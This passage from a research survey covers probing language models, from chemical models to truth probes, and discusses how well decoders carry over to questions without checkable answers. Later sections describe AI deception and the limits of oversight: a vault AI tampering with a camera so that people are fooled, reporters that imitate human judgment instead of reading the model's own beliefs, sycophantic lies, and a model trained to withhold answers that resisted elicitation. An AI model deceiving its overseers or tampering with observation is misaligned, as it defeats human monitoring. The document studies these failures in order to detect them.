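Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) probed a much wider range of labels in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*. Their models had between 500,000 and a billion parameters and were trained to predict the next token of SMILES strings. They probed the models on about 21,000 molecules, most of them known to act on particular proteins, and removed those molecules and their close relatives from the models' training data. They averaged the hidden states over each molecule's tokens and fitted linear probes for 36 properties at early, middle and late layers. They fitted a separate probe to distinguish valid strings from corrupted ones.

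| Label | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or corrupted string (accuracy) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Physicochemical properties, such as weight and calculated logP (R²) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Docking scores (R²) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Scoring formulas from a drug-design benchmark (R²) | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The probes received averages, so they could not calculate weight by adding up tokens. `CCO` and `CCOCCO` have the same proportions of carbon and oxygen, but their molecular weights are 46.07 and 90.12. A probe for weight also needs the length of the string, though even an untrained network might encode that.

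Balaji and colleagues measured how fast each probe's score improved, using a randomly initialised network as the baseline. At each stage of training, they divided the probe's gain over the random network by its final gain. In a model with 32 million parameters, the validity probe reached 90% of its final gain after 0.1 training tokens per parameter. The probes for docking scores and the benchmark formulas took 0.6, and those for physicochemical properties took 1.5. This measure shows how soon training helps but not by how much. A rise from 0.90 on the random network to 0.94 after training could give the same curve as a rise from 0.10 to 0.94.

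They conclude that the models learn syntax early and chemical meaning later. The validity result fits this, but the order of the other labels is odd. Docking scores became readable sooner than weight and calculated logP, even though they depend on how well a molecule fits a protein that the model never receives. This may be because larger molecules touch more of the protein and so tend to get better docking scores. A probe could then do fairly well with only a rough estimate of a molecule's size. To check this, researchers could use the same kind of regression to predict docking scores from weight, logP and a few atom counts, then see how much adding the hidden states improves the predictions.

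The choice of test molecules may also have helped the probe. Drug chemists often make dozens of variants of one promising compound, and these variants tend to dock similarly. Balaji and colleagues kept the model from training on relatives of the test molecules, but the probe's own training and test molecules came from the same collection, so its score of 0.82 may partly come from recognising families of compounds.

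### When probes and performance part ways

Models with better probe scores were only slightly better at designing molecules. Balaji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train each model further to write molecules that score well. Between 5 million and a billion parameters, the total docking score on five proteins improved only from −65.8 to −66.2 (lower is better), and the total on 22 other design tasks rose from 16.45 to 16.68. The large models may still have used what the probes could read. Each model received up to 10,000 scores per task during training, and Balaji and colleagues suggest that the tasks mainly measure how efficiently training uses this feedback.

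Karnysheva and colleagues found a similar gap. They fine-tuned their models on 4,200 laboratory measurements of lipophilicity and 1,127 of solubility in water, then probed again for the substructures that were common enough in each set, 60 for lipophilicity and 39 for solubility. Lipophilicity training changed the probe scores most for substructures that chemists know to attract water or fat. Nearly all the pretrained models became better at encoding carboxylic acids, which lower lipophilicity sharply. Training on the measurements seems to have focused the models on the relevant parts of the molecule. But when the researchers gave models extra pretraining on substructures they encoded poorly, the probe scores improved and the lipophilicity predictions did not necessarily become more accurate.

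The opposite can happen in general-purpose language models. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models on molecules written in nine notations, including SMILES, systematic chemical names, and two longer formats, CML and MolJSON, that list every atom and bond. Models could give very different answers about the same molecule depending on its notation. In one test, Qwen3-4B correctly counted the atoms that take part in hydrogen bonds 30% of the time with SMILES and 79% with CML.

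Raja and colleagues also used 1,000 molecules to fit linear probes that predict weight, calculated logP and polar surface area (the part of a molecule's surface that attracts water) from layer 24 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. When they asked the model directly for logP and surface area, its answers matched the true ranking much better than the probes' outputs did, in every notation. They attribute this to the model working out these properties while generating the answer, rather than storing them in a form that a linear probe can read.

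That is plausible, but the probe may also have been too weak. A thousand examples are few for a hidden state with 2,560 numbers, and the right information may be at another layer or token, as it was in the programs with chains of assignments. Qwen3 can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which the probe can't do.

The notations also ranked differently in the two tests. MolJSON gave the best probe scores, although it appeared only after Qwen3-4B's release. CML gave relatively poor probe scores, although it was among the best notations in more of the benchmark comparisons than any other. In several models, the molecules' representations clustered by notation, so a probe fitted to SMILES strings may fail on the same substances written as chemical names.

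### Features found without labels

In all these experiments, the researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a longer list of numbers, called features. Only a few features can be active for any input. After training it, researchers look at the inputs that activate each feature to see whether it corresponds to something they recognise.

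Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to SMI-TED, a model that compresses a molecule into 768 numbers and can reconstruct the molecule from them. They compared how well single features and single numbers in the hidden state ("neurons") detect 14 functional groups, using F1, a score that is 1 for a detector that finds every case and raises no false alarms. For nitrate groups, the best feature scored 1.000 and the best neuron 0.056.

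That comparison favours the features, because a model can spread information over many neurons. Balaji and colleagues made a fairer one by fitting one linear probe to all the features and another to all the neurons. The probe on the features scored higher for seven of ten common functional groups, but its F1 was at most 0.034 higher. The probe on the neurons already reached an F1 between 0.95 and 0.99. Sparse autoencoders can therefore make information easier for people to find, even when a linear probe on the neurons could already recover nearly all of it.

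Cohen and colleagues did test whether a feature affects the output. They set the feature for carbonyl groups (a carbon with a double-bonded oxygen) to zero and had SMI-TED write out the molecule. The core stayed the same, but a chain of five carbons replaced the carbonyl, so the edit did more than remove the group. At least in the examples they present, the output depends on the feature. However, the presence of a carbonyl is an exact label, and SMI-TED has to encode it to reproduce the molecule.

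Evidence for features that represent biological effects is weaker. On a dataset of toxicity to mitochondria, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers scored about the same with features (0.606) as with neurons (0.603), although they needed only 19 features compared with 213 neurons. Cohen and colleagues also describe a feature that responds to three compounds that act on opioid receptors, two of which are closely related. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, so a search could turn up one such group by chance.

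*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) studied MolFormer, one of the models that Karnysheva and colleagues probed. It found many features in the early layers that track a symbol's position in the string. When the same molecule was written with its atoms in a different order, such as `OCC` instead of `CCO`, these features changed a lot, and the later layers changed too. A valid but unusual string changed the hidden states more than an invalid one did.

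This suggests an easy check for any chemical probe. Its output should stay the same when the same substance is spelled differently. Passing isn't enough, because a probe that only counts letters would also pass. Researchers can catch such a probe with pairs like ethanol and dimethyl ether, which have the same letters and the same weight but calculated logP values of 0.00 and 0.26.

Kenneth and colleagues also summarise work by Varadi and colleagues on a model that writes SMILES one token at a time. The model represents how many more bonds an atom can form, and this representation influences which type of bond it writes next. As in the touch experiments with the robot finger, the model needed to learn this quantity to predict the next token.

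### Does the probe follow the formula or the substance?

No published study appears to have probed a model for both the calculated and the measured value of the same property and tested which one the probe's errors follow. Kenneth and colleagues come closest. They fitted linear models on 21 drug-related tasks, including measured lipophilicity, and compared MolFormer's features with standard descriptors that include calculated logP. MolFormer's features did best on 16 tasks and the descriptors on one. For lipophilicity, the most important features included one for aromatic carbons, which raised the prediction, and one for carboxylic acids, which lowered it. Both effects make chemical sense, but a formula that adds up contributions from atoms would also produce them.

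A direct test would fit a probe to calculated logP and apply it to new molecules with reliable measurements. For each molecule, let c be the calculated value, m the measured one and p the probe's output. Then

λ = Σ(p − c)(m − c) / Σ(m − c)²

is 0 if the probe follows the formula and 1 if it follows the measurement. For ethanol, c is 0.00 and m is −0.31. For 1-hexanol, an alcohol with six carbons, c is 1.56 and m about 2.03. A probe that outputs −0.20 and 1.90 gives

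λ = [(−0.20)(−0.31) + (0.34)(0.47)] / [(−0.31)² + (0.47)²] ≈ 0.70,

so it has moved most of the way from the formula to the measurements, even though nobody trained it on them.

A λ near 0 would be hard to interpret, because the training labels contain the formula's errors and a flexible probe will learn to reproduce them even if the hidden states also contain better information. A λ well above 0 would be more interesting, but it could be an accident. A probe that can't reproduce the formula exactly will smooth over some of its details, and the smoother version may happen to be closer to the truth. To check for this, researchers would need to calculate λ for the same kind of probe on token counts and on an untrained network.

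They could then fit a second probe to the gap, m − c. If it predicted the gap for new molecules, the hidden states would contain something about the substances that the formula leaves out. This test also needs the baselines, because simple cues can predict the formula's errors. From ethanol to hexanol, for example, the formula adds 0.39 for each extra carbon and its hydrogens, while the measured value rises by about 0.58. A probe could predict much of this error by counting carbons.

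Ethanol's measured logP is on many websites, so a general language model may well answer −0.31 from memory. That remembered value would still be the model's estimate, so a probe that output 0.00 would match its label but be wrong about the model. To test whether a model can work out such values, researchers need substances whose measurements it hasn't memorised. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) examines whether leading models reproduce published values digit by digit. On a lipophilicity dataset, Claude Opus 5's median error was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the reasoning setting, and its answers correlated with the measurements at 0.67 to 0.69.

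The two values must also describe the same property. Calculated logP refers to the uncharged form of a molecule. The lipophilicity data that Karnysheva and colleagues used are values of logD, which counts charged forms as well. For an acid, if only the uncharged form enters the octanol,

logD = logP − log₁₀(1 + 10^(pH − pKa)),

where pKa is the pH at which half of the acid is charged. At pH 7.4, an acid with a pKa of 4.4 has a logD about 3 units below its logP. A probe that gave the correct logP would seem to be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

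Sangster compiled and evaluated the published logP measurements for 611 simple organic compounds and recommended a value for each, with its uncertainty. Researchers could use these data, keeping only the compounds for which the formula's error is clearly larger than that uncertainty. FreeSolv, a database of about 640 small molecules, lists the energy released or absorbed when each one moves from a gas into water, both as measured and as calculated by a molecular simulation. Researchers could therefore run the same test on a second property without new laboratory work.

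## Testing whether a decoder carries over to questions without computed answers

So far, researchers have always scored probes against computed or measured answers. The engineers with the database change have no such answers, so they would have to trust a decoder fitted on other questions. Researchers can simulate that situation using questions whose answers they know, by keeping the answers hidden until the decoder has produced its readings.

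### The decoder, the recipe and the general claim

The engineers could reuse three things from work on checkable questions. The first is a fitted decoder, with its weights unchanged. The second is the set of choices used to fit one, namely the layer, token, probe type and training data. The third is the general claim that language models represent the consequences of what they read, which would at least be a reason to look for such a representation in their own case.

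Most of the probes described so far can't be reused on questions without computed answers. A probe for the value of `n` in the backup script outputs a number, which can't express a claim like "customers will lose data". To work across subjects, a decoder has to answer a question that makes sense in all of them. The obvious candidate is whether a statement is true, because "n is 2", "the block has a mass of 3 kg" and "this change will lose customers' data" can each be true or false. Such a decoder is usually called a truth probe.

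The method for fitting a decoder carries over to new material more easily than a fitted decoder does, but it requires labels for that material. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example. The researchers fitted a truth probe to 4,026 true and false statements based on general-knowledge and science questions, then applied it to real and invented citations written by a language model. Its AUC was 0.434, no better than that of a probe that used no labels. A new probe fitted to labelled citations did carry over to other citations, but someone first had to check which of the labelled citations existed.

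Some choices in training a decoder, such as which layer to read, can be made without labels from the new subject. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes estimating how uncertain a model's answer is consistently generalized better to unfamiliar data when they read middle layers rather than the last layer. Training on two or four times as many examples brought small gains on familiar data and less consistent gains on unfamiliar data.

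The general claim is the least useful. Results from Othello-GPT and the Karel model support it in small settings, but the PokeWorld models barely represented an object's drag when their training did not reward doing so. Even if the claim is broadly right, the engineers still don't know which layer to read or whether their model has any estimate of this particular consequence.

### Hiding the labels of a checkable domain

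In a masked test, researchers treat a checkable domain as if it had no simulator. They fit a truth probe on other domains, apply it to the masked one and save its outputs. Only then do they run the simulator and score the outputs. Programs, physics and chemistry allow three such tests:

| Fit the probe on | Mask | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Programs | After line 7, n is 2 | After line 7, n is 3 |
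| Programs and chemistry | Physics | The ball travels 40.8 metres | The ball travels 35.3 metres |
| Programs and physics | Chemistry | The molecule has 8 hydrogen atoms | The molecule has 10 hydrogen atoms |

No published study appears to have run this test on these three domains. Several studies have run the same kind of test on other material, and their results show where it can go wrong.

The masking has to cover every choice the researchers make, including the layer. If they try 30 layers and report the one that works best on the masked domain, they have used its labels. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured how much this matters. They fitted probes to detect questions that can't be answered from the information given, then tested them on other datasets without refitting. Before looking at the results, they defined failure to transfer as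 an average AUC of 0.65 or less on other datasets, or a drop of at least 0.20 from the score on the same dataset. Four of six models failed with the layer that worked best across all the datasets, and all six failed with a layer chosen from the training dataset alone.

AUC measures only whether true claims score higher than false ones, so it can also hide a failure that would matter to the engineers. Suppose that in the training domains true claims score about +2 and false ones about −2, so the researchers set the threshold at 0. If true claims in the masked domain score +3 and false ones +1, the AUC is 1, but the probe calls every claim true. If half the claims are false, its accuracy is only 50%. Someone with a single claim about a database needs a verdict on it, which a ranking doesn't provide. The masked test should therefore also report accuracy at a threshold fixed beforehand.

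Two comparisons show whether the probe adds anything. The first is with the model's own margin between "yes" and "no", which needs no labels. The second is with a classifier that receives only the text of the claims, because surface cues can also transfer between domains. If the false claims contain implausible numbers, a probe might learn to detect implausibility, which would work equally well on programs and on molecules. Using the right answer to a similar case as each false value would make this harder.

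### Matching the wording

Differences in wording can make a probe seem tied to one subject. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) fitted probes in four Polish language models to tell famous names of athletes, writers, musicians and cities from invented ones. Probes carried over almost perfectly among the three groups of people, with AUCs of at least 0.985, but transfer involving cities was often worse. The lowest AUC, 0.637, came from a probe fitted on cities and tested on athletes.

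The prompts for people began with "Who is" and those for cities with "What is". When Brzezinka used "What do you know about" for both writers and cities, probes fitted on writers scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in every model, so the different wording had evidently caused the drop from writers to cities. But probes fitted on cities still scored only 0.82 on writers in the two largest models, which wording doesn't explain. Brzezinka did not repeat the worst pairings, cities to athletes and cities to musicians, with matched prompts.

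These probes detect whether a name is familiar. They were much less reliable at predicting which of the famous athletes the model would describe correctly. A decoder can therefore carry over well between subjects while reading something other than truth.

Shared wording can also make transfer look better than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe fitted on one subject and tested on two others scored a perfect 1.000 in all six combinations. But the lies in every subject came from the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The paper leaves testing on other formats to future work.

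Using the same template for every domain, and for true and false claims, avoids both problems, because a change of template can't disrupt the transfer and the template can't reveal the label. Researchers should then reword the masked claims and test again, because a probe may rely on particular phrases. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) describes a probe for whether a moral question is framed in terms of rules or consequences. It was right at least 90% of the time on three of four held-out sources, but only 59% of the time on questions rewritten to remove the telltale phrases. Classifiers that only counted words fell from 100% to chance, so the probe had learned something beyond word counts, but a keyword search scored 75%.

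### From sums to facts

The published test closest to the proposed one moves from arithmetic, which a program can check, to facts about cities, which a program can't compute. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted linear truth probes to statements such as "37 + 15 = 52". The false sums were off by at most 10, so the errors were not obvious. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted on these sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in, including negated and combined ones. When the prompt asked the model whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0.

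The same probe did much worse on longer sums, scoring lower on expressions with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, and lower still on those with three. A probe fitted on two-operation expressions scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. A similar drop occurred within geography. A probe fitted on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while one fitted on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

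In this experiment, a probe carried over between subjects more easily than from simple to complex questions. That is discouraging for the engineers, because whether a change loses data depends on a chain of intermediate conclusions about the code, the servers and the backups. The arithmetic results may not show a fault in the probe, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the longer sums, and a belief decoder should not find the right answer in a model that hasn't worked it out. That explanation fits the five-city result less well, because a probe could recover those answers when fitted to them. However, the harder statements were also longer, and all the models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

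The experiment also helps explain the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found with negated sentences. At layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem had disappeared by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly represent whether a sentence fits an affirmative or negative pattern, and that the model has not yet computed whether the sentence is true.

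In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had instead attributed such failures to the model. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUC on negated statements was above 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. More capable models may well represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer. They read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues report that the signals for truth and for sentence pattern are about equally strong. Probes fitted a few layers later might therefore have avoided some of the failures on that model.

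### Kinds of truth, lies and missing information

Truth probes also transfer well between some very different kinds of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements whose truth depends on definitions, observation, logic, a work of fiction, or common moral standards. A probe fitted on any one kind generally worked well on the others.

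Truth probes carried over less well to lying. In one dataset, the model first answered a science question, then changed its answer after a supposed expert said they preferred another one. Probes fitted on ordinary statements detected these sycophantic lies with an AUC of only about 0.55. In another dataset, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies because they broke the instruction. Probes fitted on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 here too, and a probe fitted on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary ones.

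The score of 0.28 is more informative than the score of 0.55, because reversing the probe's output would give 0.72. If a probe trained to label true statements as lies partly reads literal truth, its output should be reversed on ordinary statements. This can't fully explain the result, because an ordinary truth probe should then score well below 0.5 on the pretend-dishonest statements, and it scored about 0.55. The instruction to pretend seems to change how the model represents truth as well as which statements count as lies.

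When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all the datasets together, it worked well on every one. The datasets therefore share a signal, although fitting on a single dataset did not isolate it. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception. The shared signal may also not be the one the model uses. In a smaller Llama model, adding directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while adding the shared direction slightly reduced it.

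The labels in the sycophancy dataset depend on whether the model changed its earlier answer, not on which answer is correct. Researchers could therefore collect the same kind of label for open-world questions, even those whose answers nobody knows. They would have to assume that the model's first answer was its own estimate, which is plausible, but not certain, when nothing in the prompt favours a particular answer.

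Missing information is another property that applies in every subject, and open-world questions often lack facts needed to answer them. A maths problem may omit a quantity, and a passage may not contain the answer to a question about it. Kamiński and colleagues' probes for missing information transferred between two sets of maths problems with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two sets of passages with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Between maths and passages, the AUCs were 0.66 to 0.94 at the layer that worked best across the first four datasets. Adding two more datasets changed the best common layer in half of the models. At the new layers, the AUCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 with the original passages and from 0.17 to 0.90 with the added ones. A test of one model at one layer could therefore have shown either excellent transfer or a probe that tended to give the wrong answer.

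The format also mattered. Kamiński and colleagues applied the same probes to conversations in which a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, the probe indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. An assistant controlled by the probe would therefore stop asking questions before it had the information it needed.

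### Easy questions, quirky models and their successors

Before these studies, researchers mostly trained on easy questions with reliable labels and hoped the result would work on hard ones, an approach called easy-to-hard generalisation. In 2024, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues applied this idea to "quirky" models, which they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes to easy questions for Alice and tested them on harder questions for Bob. The best method recovered about 75% of the AUC that the model's own answers lost when Bob appeared. This was encouraging, but making one fixed error in response to a keyword is a simple form of dishonesty, and the researchers had trained the model on the relevant answers.

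In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard probes and methods trained without labels under harder conditions, on tasks whose labels they hid during training. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They hid labels less strictly than the proposed test does, because they chose the layer by how well one method did on labelled maths problems, and used labels to decide whether a high or a low score from an unsupervised probe meant "true".

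That probe did best on computer commands. On Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked harmless sequences of commands above malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87, which is striking for a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers. On the 8-billion-parameter version it scored 0.67, although another method reached 0.75 when its training set was balanced. These results only cover malicious commands, but commands can do harm without being malicious, as when an ordinary backup script deleted research files in Kyoto.

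Other tests showed that a method may pick up a property that stands out more than truth, a problem that is likely to affect open-world questions. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. On political claims, nearly all the methods predicted the speaker's political leaning better than the claim's accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

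The second problem is overconfidence. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions, which are right or wrong, with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give the political statements scores in the middle. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A figure of 50% would mean the scores were equally spread out on both, and no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. If the engineers' model has no settled estimate of whether data will be lost, the decoder would still output a score, possibly an extreme one. Without labels, nobody would notice the error until something went wrong, which Canavan and colleagues call a silent failure.

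They also tried combining several probes, and mixing easy labelled questions with hard unlabelled ones. Both methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), another follow-up to the quirky models, describes a model trained to withhold solutions in a task about code vulnerabilities. It reports that the model resisted all the elicitation methods tested.

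### A bound that needs the missing labels

Learning theory has a formula for what a decoder's record in one domain implies about another. Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010. They call the domain with labels the source and the new one the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ.

- The source error is the share of source claims that the probe gets wrong.
- The divergence compares the two domains. Take any two probes of the chosen type and find how often they disagree on source claims and on target claims. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair of probes can produce.
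- Here λ is the lowest combined error that a single probe could achieve, adding its error on the source to its error on the target.

Suppose a probe gets 4% of source claims wrong. Two linear probes that disagree on 5% of source claims may disagree on up to 20% of target claims, and no pair shows a larger difference, so half the divergence is 0.15. The best single probe for both domains gets 2% of source claims and 3% of target claims wrong, so λ is 0.05. The bound is then

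0.04 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.24,

which guarantees that the original probe gets at most 24% of target claims wrong.

The engineers could estimate the first two terms, because the source has labels and the divergence depends only on hidden states, which they can record for any claim. But to find λ, they would have to know that the best probe is wrong on 3% of target claims, which they can't measure without target labels.

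Suppose the target domain's hidden states have exactly the same distribution as the source's, so the divergence is 0. The probe is wrong on 4% of target claims if the same pattern indicates truth in both domains, and on 96% if the pattern is reversed. In the reversed case, any probe's error rates on the two domains add up to 1, so λ is 1. Because the hidden states have the same distribution in both cases, only labels can show which case applies. Poulis and colleagues found close to such a reversal between affirmative and negated sentences in the early layers they studied.

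The divergence is also likely to be large. If a linear classifier can recognise 95% of chemistry claims from their hidden states and mistakes only 5% of program claims for chemistry, half the divergence is at least 0.90. Even with λ at 0, the bound would then allow an error of 94% or more. The bound therefore can't guarantee that a probe will carry over between subjects that the model represents differently, but the probe may still do so. Sums and sentences about cities must be easy to tell apart, yet a probe trained on one reached an AUC of 0.96 on the other.

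Ying and colleagues found a much better predictor of transfer, which accounted for 98% of the variation in their results. For a probe with weights w_A and another with weights w_B, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. It is not surprising that a probe works well if its outputs agree with those of a probe fitted to the target. But fitting that second probe takes target labels, so the engineers could not use this measure either.

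### What a perfect score would establish

Suppose the probe in a masked test correctly classifies all 300 claims in the masked domain. If its true error rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials with no failures.

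The bound applies only if future claims are drawn in the same way as the 300. If the 300 consist of ten claims about each of 30 programs, and the probe tends to be right or wrong about a whole program at once, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 and the bound is closer to 10%. The calculation gives no bound for claims about next year's database changes, because they come from a different source.

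Counting domains instead of claims gives a far weaker result. Even if the probe passed all three masked tests and the three domains were a random sample of subjects, it could still fail in up to 63% of subjects, because a probe with that failure rate would pass all three tests about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05). The sample also wouldn't be random, since researchers would choose programs, physics and chemistry because simulators can answer some of their questions.

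## What success on checkable questions supports about open-world beliefs

Counting passed tests is therefore not enough for the engineers with the database change. They need a reason to think that whatever made the decoder work on checkable questions also holds for their question. Suppose the decoder outputs "true" for the claim "this change will lose customers' data". The argument for treating this output as the model's estimate has four premises:

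1. The decoder is accurate on checkable questions.
2. It is accurate because it reads the model's own estimate.
3. The model represents open-world consequences in the same form as checkable ones.
4. Nothing in training makes the output differ where nobody can check it.

Even if all four premises are true, the engineers learn only what the model estimates, and the model may be wrong about the backups. The argument also fails if any premise is false. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

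### Accuracy where the model should be right

Accuracy on checkable questions is the easiest premise to test, because a simulator supplies the answers. But a belief decoder should reproduce the model's mistakes, so it seems wrong to require accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that interpretation has to start somewhere. Someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language begins with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the simple ones. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody could make sense of a speaker's beliefs without this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require accuracy only on claims whose truth researchers know and which the model should get right.

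They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since misleading training data could give a model sensible but false beliefs. They rejected this for large models because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet should believe. They accept that this requirement may suit models trained on synthetic data. The labels in the experiment with random symbol sequences met the standard of reasonable belief.

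For programs, researchers can follow this advice by first scoring the decoder on cases the model answers correctly. Cases the model gets wrong then help show whose estimate the decoder is reading.

### Two reporters that agree on every checked case

Baselines can expose a decoder that relies on surface cues or computes the answer itself. A decoder is harder to detect if it reads something the model computes other than its estimate of the truth, such as its prediction of what a person checking the claim would conclude.

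*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's devices. Its predictor receives the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. One way to get such a video is to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its computation contains information that the video leaves out.

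To get at this information, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A reporter is a kind of decoder. The developers train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases that people can't follow. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce:

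- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and outputs whether it lies inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The people were right in every training case, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same error on those cases. They differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, in which case the translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes". If the people had mislabelled some training cases, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

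A linear probe's simplicity does not guarantee that it translates the model's beliefs instead of simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity to favour translation, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. In their counterexample, the human model has a fixed size, but the mapping grows as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. If the concepts differ enough, translation becomes the more complex task.

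Language models learn to predict human text, so they probably already represent what a typical writer would say about a claim. A linear probe could read that representation without simulating a writer itself. A probe's simplicity is therefore good evidence that it reads something the model already computed, but not that it reads the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true.

Choosing an early layer does not solve this either. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring reporters that read early stages of the computation, before the predictor has worked out the final video. They imagined a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to see nothing wrong, but the robber might still not take the diamond. A predictor could therefore compute what people will believe before it computes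 what is true.

### What a simulator adds

Better labels can rule out particular bad reporters. In one proposal that Christiano and colleagues examine, a person plans the tampering and then labels the case. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and this person exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets some training cases wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred would get those cases right but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. If AI assistants teach people that physics, the labels rule out this reporter too, but not one that imitates people who have learned it.

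A simulator improves the labels in the same way. In the table, the model has worked out that all three database changes will lose data. The columns show the outputs of a direct translator and of two reporters that imitate an engineer.

| Proposed change | Direct translator | Imitates an unaided engineer | Imitates an engineer with a test copy | Label from the test copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly deletes a whole table | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
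| Deletes records through an obscure rounding error | Loss | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Deletes records only when live servers update at different times | Loss | No loss | No loss | None for the live system |

The rounding error rules out the reporter that imitates an unaided engineer. The translator and the reporter that imitates an engineer with a test copy differ only on the staggered update, and nobody can label that case with the test copy. A simulator of staggered updates would supply the missing label, but the labels would still fit a reporter that imitates an engineer with the simulator.

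Better simulators are progress because each one leaves fewer cases in which an imitator and a translator give different answers. An exact simulator also makes no mistakes on its own questions, so its labels, unlike those from humans, contain no errors that the model could learn to copy.

Researchers can also withhold a good simulator while fitting the decoder. They could fit the decoder to throws where the vacuum formula and a simulation with air resistance nearly agree, such as throws of heavy balls at low speed, and then test it on light, fast balls, where the two differ a lot. A decoder that outputs the vacuum distance for a table-tennis ball is imitating the vacuum formula, which is the cruder checker. The proposed comparison of calculated and measured logP has the same design. Passing such a test rules out imitation of the cruder checker, but not of the better one.

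Another test compares the decoder's outputs on nearly identical cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that a bad decoder can be caught if it reports tampering when people can see it, but not in an almost identical case where they can't. A programmer can easily produce such a pair by writing the same deletion twice, once plainly and once behind several layers of function calls, and running both versions to confirm that they delete the same records. Researchers would have to check separately that the model can follow the obscure version, because a faithful decoder should miss the deletion if the model does. Christiano and colleagues warn that a bad decoder could also learn to keep its answers consistent.

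### Finding human concepts in the model

The premise that open-world consequences have the same form holds only if the model represents something corresponding to "customers lose data". An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a model's description correspond to which human concepts. Christiano and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for models that make predictions by inference in an unfamiliar probabilistic model.

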